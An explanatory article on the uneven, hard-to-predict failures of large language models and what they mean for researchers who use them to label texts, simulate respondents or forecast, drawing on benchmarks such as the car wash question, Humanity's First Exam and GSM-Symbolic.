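# Unpredictable failures of large language models and their use as research instruments

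## How language models are used as research instruments

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The user gives the model a prompt, which is all of the input text, including any instructions, and the model continues it. Over the past few years, social scientists and economists have begun to use LLMs for measurement. For example, a researcher gives a model ten thousand press reports, asks it to label each one, and analyses the labels as data.

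Researchers use language models to read large sets of reports because reading ten thousand by hand takes a team of people a long time. But models that solve problems experts can't still fail some questions that most people find easy, and it is hard to predict which ones. While someone chatting with a model may notice such a mistake, a researcher who never checks the model's answers against the reports will include it in the findings.

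### How a model comes to give an answer

Training begins with an enormous body of text: web pages, books, transcripts of videos. The network gets a passage with the next word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the network should give a high probability to "deserved" or "expected" and almost none to "grapes". An algorithm called back-propagation then computes which of the network's connection strengths to change, and by how much, to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of these strengths. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

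A network with only this training continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), a framework for economists, describes the further training. Developers fine-tune the network to follow instructions, train it toward the answers people prefer when comparing its outputs, and have it practise on problems with checkable answers. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A researcher who uses a model to sort bills by policy topic therefore relies on an ability that developed through training for other purposes. The researcher usually cannot find out what the training data contained, because many developers keep it secret.

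The same prompt can yield different answers because the network outputs a list of probabilities at each step, and the software picks one token from it, normally at random. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but often they don't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

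The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. When He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the server down, from 26 to 42 seconds in a test with a smaller model.

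Companies also change their models without announcing it. Ludwig and colleagues cite work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which the same prompt to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats setting the temperature to 0 as one of several precautions, along with archiving the raw outputs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds the option of running a model with published weights on one's own machines, which at least keeps the model from changing during a project.

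### What researchers use them for

Labelling texts is the most straightforward use. The Congressional Bills Project holds descriptions of more than 400,000 bills from the US Congress, and a political scientist might want to know how a bill's policy topic relates to its sponsor's party. Ludwig and colleagues write the topic as V = f\*(r), where r is the text and f\* is the procedure the researcher would use with unlimited time and money, typically careful reading by an expert. The researcher instead uses the model's label, V̂, and computes the relation between V̂ and party. This can differ from the relation between V and party if the model's errors are more common for one party's bills than for the other's.

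Models can also stand in for survey respondents or participants in an experiment. Psychologists have long known that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests for the same effect in models. The researchers ran a simulated social network, then had models rate the truth, importance, sentiment and interest of statements, only some of which had appeared on the network. One preliminary analysis covered 287,996 observations from three small open models, far more than most laboratories could collect from people. Even if every rating is a sensible answer to the prompt, the study is still misleading if people would have reacted differently.

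The third use is forecasting from text. For example, a researcher gives the model a headline reporting that Bank of New York Mellon earned $0.94 a share in a quarter when analysts expected $0.97, and asks whether the share price will rise. The researcher repeats this for thousands of headlines and compares the answers with what the prices did. This makes errors easy to count, but if the training data included those outcomes, the test measures memory instead of forecasting ability.

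### Unpredictable for whom?

Whether a failure is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it and what they know. It also helps to distinguish failures that vary between tasks, between wordings of the same question, and between runs of the same prompt.

A language model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks much the same to a person. Ludwig and colleagues cite a model that could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but could not compute (7/5)x + 31. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports a more recent case. The rules of chess are the same in every position, but the models proposed illegal moves more often as positions became less familiar. With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5 did so in more than 10% of the unfamiliar positions, even though it used about five times as many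 reasoning tokens on them as on familiar ones. The study did not test human players, so it can't show whether people would play as well in unfamiliar positions. Legality is a safer measure than move quality, because a person who knows the rules should slow down on a strange board but not start breaking them. These failures would baffle someone who had only watched GPT-5 play ordinary positions, but knowing how far each position was from familiar ones would have let them predict at least where the failures would cluster.

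The economist Joshua Gans builds a theory on this difference in information. In the model of Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line, the AI knows the right answer at scattered points, and it interpolates between them. For a task x between neighbouring known points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a),

which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. The user doesn't know where the points are and sees only an average. Gans's illustration is a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres in alternation. An engineer who counts each span once reports an average of 5 metres. A walker spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Twice as many pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still spend 80%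 of the way on the long ones. A walker who can see the pylons can use the short spans and refuse the rest.

Gans chose these assumptions to make the mathematics tractable, and they are not evidence of how real models fail. The difference between 5 and 6.8 also depends on how the engineer samples, because a test that drew its questions the way users draw their tasks would give 6.8. Gans's model does show that failures can follow a fixed pattern and still surprise every user.

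A model's labels can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that all asked a model to sort questions by the type of answer they call for (a number, a place, a person and so on). On 500 test questions at temperature 0, accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.392 to 0.756 for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question and worst when asked what kind of answer someone posing the question would expect. Most researchers would have accepted either prompt. On a second task, grading the truthfulness of political claims, the labels depended much less on the wording.

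Both of Liu's models are small and old by now, so researchers shouldn't assume the same size of spread in current ones. But with any model, a researcher who uses only one prompt can't see whether another wording would have changed the labels. With twenty prompts, the researcher can see which texts change label and take a majority vote. In Liu's data, a majority vote over ten prompts raised average accuracy by roughly 9%. Finding out which wording is right still requires labels from a trusted reader.

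A language model can give different results when it repeats the same analysis. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse twelve years of government appointments in New Brunswick. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments, compute reappointment rates by department and year, and regress the rate on the total number of appointments. The study ran each combination of model, temperature and prompting style ten times, for 480 attempts in all. Identical set-ups produced different slopes, some positive and some negative. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analysis had, but a few would have led a reader to report one. The differences came largely from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records or treated missing values. The instructions left some of these choices open, so some of the variation is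 the kind that human analysts also show. For example, when 29 teams analysed the same data on football referees and red cards, 20 found a significant effect and 9 did not.

Repeated runs don't always vary. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* found that its three models' ratings were effectively deterministic for identical prompts. Two runs probably have fewer chances to differ in a short rating than in a long script. Anyone can measure this variation by running the prompt again, and whoever controls the server can remove much of it. But agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong label every time.

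### Capability, reliability and "superhuman"

A model is capable of a task if it can succeed at it, and reliable if it succeeds every time. Two scores measure the difference. Pass@k is the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all k. Two models with the same average accuracy of 90% can differ on both scores. If a model has an independent 0.9 chance of success on every attempt at every question, its pass@5 is above 0.9999 and its pass^5 is about 0.59. If it always answers nine questions in ten correctly and always fails the tenth, both scores are 0.90. A high pass@k is often enough for programmers, because they can run tests and keep the attempt that works, but a researcher with ten thousand unread texts has no such test and usually takes the first answer.

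Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how capability and reliability changed across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models as agents that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, while their combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Rewording the instructions still made many of them perform worse, though the latest models did modestly better. The models' stated confidence came to match their success rates more closely, but on one of the two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) it became hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That benchmark had 165 tasks and the other only 26, so the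 trends are rough, and labelling a paragraph is simpler than the tasks in either benchmark. Still, the result counts against assuming that reliability improves automatically with capability.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that the meaning of "superhuman" depends on whether a model is compared with average adults or with experts. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against an expert average of 6.24. The margin over a random sample of adults would presumably be much larger. They also treat jaggedness, the unevenness of a model's strengths and weaknesses, as relative to the comparison group, and propose an index for it. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would count as smooth. When a model is used for research, the relevant comparison is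 with whoever would otherwise do the work, and a model that outperforms hurried crowd workers may still do worse than a trained coder.

### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remain difficult or impossible for them. Others generalized this into a rule that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the rule. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The tasks that remain are easy for one and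 hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the rule. Narayanan also notes that object recognition was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012. His criticism seems right, and it leaves researchers without a simple rule for predicting where a machine will fail.

The current vocabulary dates from September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the term "jagged technological frontier" in reporting an experiment with management consultants. They meant that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as difficult. O'Toole (2026) traces the term's later history in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the term "jagged intelligence", with the example of a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9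 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before. Karpathy also wrote that some things work and others fail badly, "and it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in The Irish Times, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, 2026).

Mitchell's essay for The Yale Review, published in June 2026, uses this to criticise how the field tests its models. Benchmark questions leak into training data. Scores measure accuracy but not whether a model would still answer correctly if the question changed slightly. A model may also be right for a bad reason, like the network that classified skin lesions partly by whether the photograph contained a ruler. And exams written for people are designed for candidates who haven't memorised large parts of the internet.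 Mitchell's central claim is that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in these models. Newer models have overtaken those in several of the essay's examples, but the claim doesn't rest on any single example.

### Why success elsewhere may not carry over

That claim, if it holds, undermines researchers' routine inference that an instrument will work in a new use because it worked in similar ones. Researchers may reasonably give party manifestos to an assistant who has coded parliamentary speeches well, since someone who can code one can nearly always code the other. Ludwig and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people reason the same way about models. If a model does very well in an advanced chemistry exam, we assume it can handle other chemistry.

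However, two tasks that a person judges to be similar may not be similar for a model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, and that people's intuitions about how model behaviour carries over from one task to another are therefore badly wrong. The paper accepts that a new release may fix any particular failure it describes, perhaps before publication. This makes it harder for researchers to work from a list of known weaknesses.

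None of this proves that the inference often fails or that the errors are large enough to change many findings. People's performance is uneven too, and a model that mislabels a few texts in a thousand may do no harm. But a published success with speeches doesn't show that the same model, with another prompt, will label manifestos correctly. The researcher has to check the model on the manifestos, against labels or outcomes that don't come from the model.

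## Reported cases: expert-level results beside elementary errors

Most people first hear about this unevenness through individual cases, such as a report that a model has done what specialists could not, or a screenshot of a model failing at something trivial. Such reports go out of date quickly, so it matters which model failed, when, and whether current models still fail in the same way.

### Two results that had eluded experts

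On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the number of primes below a given number stays very close to a standard estimate, and many people considered this the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, a Fortune newsletter, that Alpöge used a model Anthropic had not yet released. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and no paper explains it. On 21 November two organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof. Lean is a system in which a computer checks every step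 of a proof.

In August, Scientific American had correctly reported that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem (Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). That report was out of date by the end of November.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

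People can check both results without trusting the model. A computer verifies the proof, and cryptographers can work through the attack. Only the version that passed the check counted, so these results show great capability but are weak evidence of reliability. The newsletter in which Kahn reported the proof also mentions that many models remain poor at basic office tasks.

### A chess app with illegal positions

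In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Patrick Mineault, Thomas Griffiths and Sean Escola asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro for a web app in which a user could practise three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. None of the models could reliably produce a working app from a single prompt. They wrote hundreds of lines of valid code, including a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might have struggled with, but the positions on the board were often illegal. In the paper's example, it is White's turn and Black is already in check, which can't happen because Black would have had to get out of check first.

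The program had already imported a chess library that could have tested each position. Claude Code, which built the app, didn't use the library to test them even after several failures, and kept producing new positions in the same way. The three researchers attribute this to a lack of self-monitoring, which they trace to gaps in the training data.

All three models came out in November 2025, and it is unclear whether current models still make this mistake. The case matters either way to anyone who asks a model to write an analysis script, because the app ran and looked finished, and only someone who knew chess and looked at the board would have noticed the mistake.

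### The car wash

Early in 2026, people began asking chatbots whether they should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many models recommended walking.

The most extensive test comes from Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service (Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). When Opper asked each model once, 42 of the 53 said to walk. When it asked each model ten times, five said "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 never did, and 15 varied. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time.

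The overall success rate barely changed when the models had to answer repeatedly, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The models got 11 of 53 answers right in the first round (21%) and 106 of 530 in the second (20%). The repeated runs did change which models looked good. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave much the same argument in all ten reruns, but concluded each time that the user should walk.

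The company also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that. The question is easy, but the car's location isn't given, which may explain some of the wrong answers from both people and models.

The answer also depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 100-metre version of the question, with 20 trials for each prompt. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%, and combining everything raised it to 100%.

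The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the reasoning instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. A researcher could have the same problem after testing a short labelling instruction and then adding a codebook and formatting rules before the real run.

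Somewhat newer models still fail at questions of the same type. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions that invite a calculation about something impossible, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't go on to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 54.8% of the questions and GPT-5.5 on 45.5%, while eight of the 12 models passed on fewer than 30%. GLM-5.1 passed on 27.1%, and on another 44.0% it recognised the impossibility but still went along with the request.

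The researchers tried candidate questions on a strong model, kept those it failed, and had another model rewrite the rest to make the problem harder to spot. As Wu and colleagues point out, the resulting set exposes weaknesses but can't be used to estimate how common they are in everyday use. A model that answers the original question correctly can still fail many of these. Claude Opus 4.6 got the car wash question right ten times out of ten in Opper's test but passed only 44.5% of the questions in this set. Neither test includes the flagship models of late 2026.

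### Counting letters and comparing decimals

Two of the best-known failures date from the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's and also told users that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Karpathy used the number comparison to illustrate jagged intelligence. OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in September 2024 and reasoned before answering, counted the r's correctly. But in August 2025, users got the new GPT-5 to say that "blueberry" contains three b's.

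Current models that reason before answering can spell a word out letter by letter, and they rarely seem to fail on these exact questions. But the questions have become poor tests, because so many articles and posts discuss them that a model may have learned the answers from its training data. A correct count for "strawberry" is weak evidence that the model can count the letters in a word nobody has written about.

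### OpenAI's records of real work

Trick questions are a small part of what people ask models to do, so records of ordinary work are also useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. The average success rate would have underestimated the agents' performance on the monitoring tasks and greatly overestimated it on the coding tasks.

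The agents also did worse on longer tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If a longer task were equivalent to two shorter ones in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, the agents would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks in October. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola find a similar pattern in test data on software tasks. For models since GPT-4, the risk of failure per unit of task length falls as tasks get longer. But models are still much less reliable on long tasks than the headline numbers suggest. Anthropic's Mythos completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a model of this kind reaches 80% only on tasks about a fifth as long, or roughly three hours for Mythos.

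OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they stopped assigning tasks that usually failed, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. The figures also lack a human comparison. People may also find serving code harder than monitoring, in which case part of the difference between 79% and 25% is due to difficulty that people and agents share.

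### One model, two scores on the same test

A score also depends on the software around the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, players have to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

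OpenAI has described how such a difference can arise with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Two settings raised its score on the same test. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses the record of a long session so the model can continue from it.

The score of 100% shows what Astra can do with suitable software, while 70.3% is the better figure for comparing it with models from other companies. Researchers can't infer from either score how Astra will perform in a third set-up, such as a script that sends one text at a time. Likewise, a screenshot of a failure in a chat app is evidence about that app on that day, including its settings and any instructions that the user can't see.

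### Measuring jaggedness

Whether models are becoming more even is hard to judge from a pile of cases. The index that Morris and colleagues propose would replace them with a single number. For each task it takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 2 means that the model scored two standard deviations above the average person in the comparison group. The next step is clipping: any z above a limit such as 3 becomes 3, and any z below −3 becomes −3. This stops one extreme score from dominating the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

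J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

If a model is better than people by the same margin on every task, J is 0. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two Gemini models and two tests. On the AIME mathematics competition, the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the human average is 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8%.

| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Mean z | J |
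|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the mean lies halfway between the two scores, so J is half the gap between them. J is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Morris and colleagues take the drop as a sign that Gemini's capabilities are becoming smoother, though they call the example simplified and leave proper estimates to future research.

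The example can't support that reading, because one more task could reverse it. If both models had also scored −2 on a third task, J would rise from 1.70 to 1.76, and the newer model would count as the more jagged one. The two original tasks show only that Gemini improved more on visual puzzles than on competition mathematics.

It also had more room to improve on the puzzles. The AIME has a maximum of 15 points, so no model can score above z = 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, which would reflect only the tests' maximum scores. Clipping can also hide real differences, because a model more than three standard deviations above people on every task gets a J of 0, however much its margins differ.

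The comparison groups are also a problem, because the AIME average comes from people Morris and colleagues count as experts, while they describe the ARC-AGI-1 figure simply as a human average. An index over many tasks, chosen in advance and with one comparison group, would be much more informative. But it would still give averages for whole tasks, and a researcher needs to know which individual texts a model will get wrong.

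### How far individual cases go

A reported case can refute a claim that a model never makes a certain mistake, provided the report gives the model's exact version, the date, the full prompt, the settings and the number of attempts. Researchers can also use such cases to decide what to include when they check a model on their own data. After the car wash case, for example, they could include texts that contain prominent but irrelevant numbers.

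Reported cases can't show how common failures are, because people share the absurd ones. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent. But a model that gave an absurd answer to one question in 100,000 and received 100 million questions a day would produce 1,000 absurd answers daily, plenty for social media, and most researchers would never see one. Nobody would post about a model that mislabels one press report in fifty in a sensible tone, though it could do far more damage to a study.

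Developers also see the famous failures and can train the next model on them. When a well-known mistake disappears, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model has improved in general or only on that question. The fix can therefore make the model look better than it is, while people who still cite the old failure may underrate current models. To find out how often a model fails, someone has to choose the questions before seeing its answers and count the successes as well as the failures.

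## Controlled tests: the same skill, a changed question

Many controlled tests measure the same skill several times, changing only details that shouldn't matter much, such as the names in a story or the layout of a picture. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish tasks a model does badly from tasks it seems to do adequately but becomes unreliable at after minor changes. An ordinary benchmark score reveals poor performance but can hide this unreliability.

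### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind published the newest test of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam*, on 24 November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

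The researchers began with failures that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or obeying a formatting rule, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a model's failure look absurd. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each candidate question four times and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

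The final prompts form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has one original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic. The exam has three main scores:

- Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct.
- Family pass@4 gives credit for solving a family at least once over repeated attempts.
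- Family pass^4 gives credit only if the model answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, at 92.4%. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Even the weakest model solved nearly every family at least once, so its low score mostly reflects inconsistency rather than missing skills.

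Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% that came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% that came from miscounting objects (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Only 228 of the 544 prompts are pure text, so these results should worry a researcher who codes photographs or scanned charts more than one who codes press reports.

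### Errors that cluster

A model with 97% accuracy may sound as if it would get through almost any family. Suppose that it has the same chance p of being right on every attempt, and that its errors are independent, like separate rolls of a die. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If errors are independent and p = 0.97, the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts at a prompt is 0.999999, and the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is 0.97¹⁶ = 0.614. The top five models cleared 85.8% of the families, much more than 61.4%. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, which would give 0.978¹⁶ = 0.70 under the same assumption, but it cleared 92.4%.

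The definition's count of 16 answers matters here. If a family required only one attempt at each of its four prompts, independent errors would give 0.97⁴ = 88.5%, and the observed 85.8% would look roughly like what chance produces.

With 16 answers per family, the results mean that errors cluster in a minority of families. Suppose a model always answers correctly in 90% of families and has a 0.7 chance of getting each answer right in the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97%, but it gets all 16 answers right in just over 90% of families, because 0.7¹⁶ is only 0.003. Astra's results suggest a similar pattern. It failed 7.6% of the families, or about ten of the 136, and 2.2% of its answers were wrong. If all the wrong answers fell in those ten families, Astra got about 29% of the answers there wrong.

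Clustering has mixed consequences for research. Repeated runs can expose unstable answers. If a model has a 0.7 chance of labelling a text correctly, four runs will include both right and wrong labels about three times in four. But clustered errors are less likely to cancel out. If the difficult texts come mostly from one newspaper or one party, a model with a 3% error rate overall could have a 20% error rate in the group the study is about.

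*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) measured consistency on harder work, finding the root causes of faults. Two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, attempted every case three times. The study scores each attempt s as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. For N cases and three passes p it defines

A = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ sᵢₚ and U = (1/N) Σᵢ (maxₚ sᵢₚ − minₚ sᵢₚ).

A is the share of cases solved in at least one of three passes (pass@3). U is the share solved in some passes but not all, so A − U is the share solved in all three (pass^3). Switching from Luna to Sol raised A by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method, but cut U from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, one method scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three passes, so a researcher who ran each method once could have ranked the methods wrongly.

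This result is more encouraging than Rabanser and colleagues' finding that consistency had risen only a little across two years of models, but it covers only two models and one type of task. When the models had to answer in one step instead of investigating as agents, they failed 26% of the cases in all three passes.

As with the impossible requests that Wu and colleagues collected, the filtering made Humanity's First Exam harder for models than a random sample of simple questions, so its percentages aren't error rates for everyday use. But a question could pass the filter even if models rarely got it wrong. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a question would have an 18% chance of passing (1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18). The exam can therefore contain questions that most models almost always get right, which is one reason single-attempt scores can reach 98%.

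### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Some early tests of this kind used school arithmetic. GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

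Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this spread as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce it. If a model has an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 16 points.

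Two other results are harder to explain this way. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on the altered ones, as one would expect if some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. New numbers also lowered scores more than new names did, although the researchers kept the numbers in a range where the models could do the arithmetic. However, the scores of GPT-4o and Llama3-8b barely fell.

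The largest drops came from adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and OpenAI's o1-preview lost about 17 percentage points. Giving the models solved examples with similar irrelevant clauses didn't eliminate these errors.

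*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) names three other groups that got similar results by inserting irrelevant text into GSM8K problems between 2023 and 2025, and looks for the parts of the model responsible. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that newer models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1) solved standard word problems almost perfectly but did worse when the obvious calculation ignores something about the real world. A classic example asks how long a runner will take to run a kilometre if their best time for 100 metres is 17 seconds. Multiplying by ten gives the wrong answer because the runner can't keep up that pace for a whole kilometre.

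Using a model to code news reports or interview transcripts poses much the same problem as these tests, because real texts are also full of irrelevant clauses. For example, a report on a company's profits may mention a lawsuit that ended years ago, which the model must ignore when it labels the company's current legal risk.

### Common and rare versions of a task

The temperature-conversion example that Ludwig and colleagues cite comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. McCoy's team also had GPT-4 decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The decoding rule was the same for every message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the original message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

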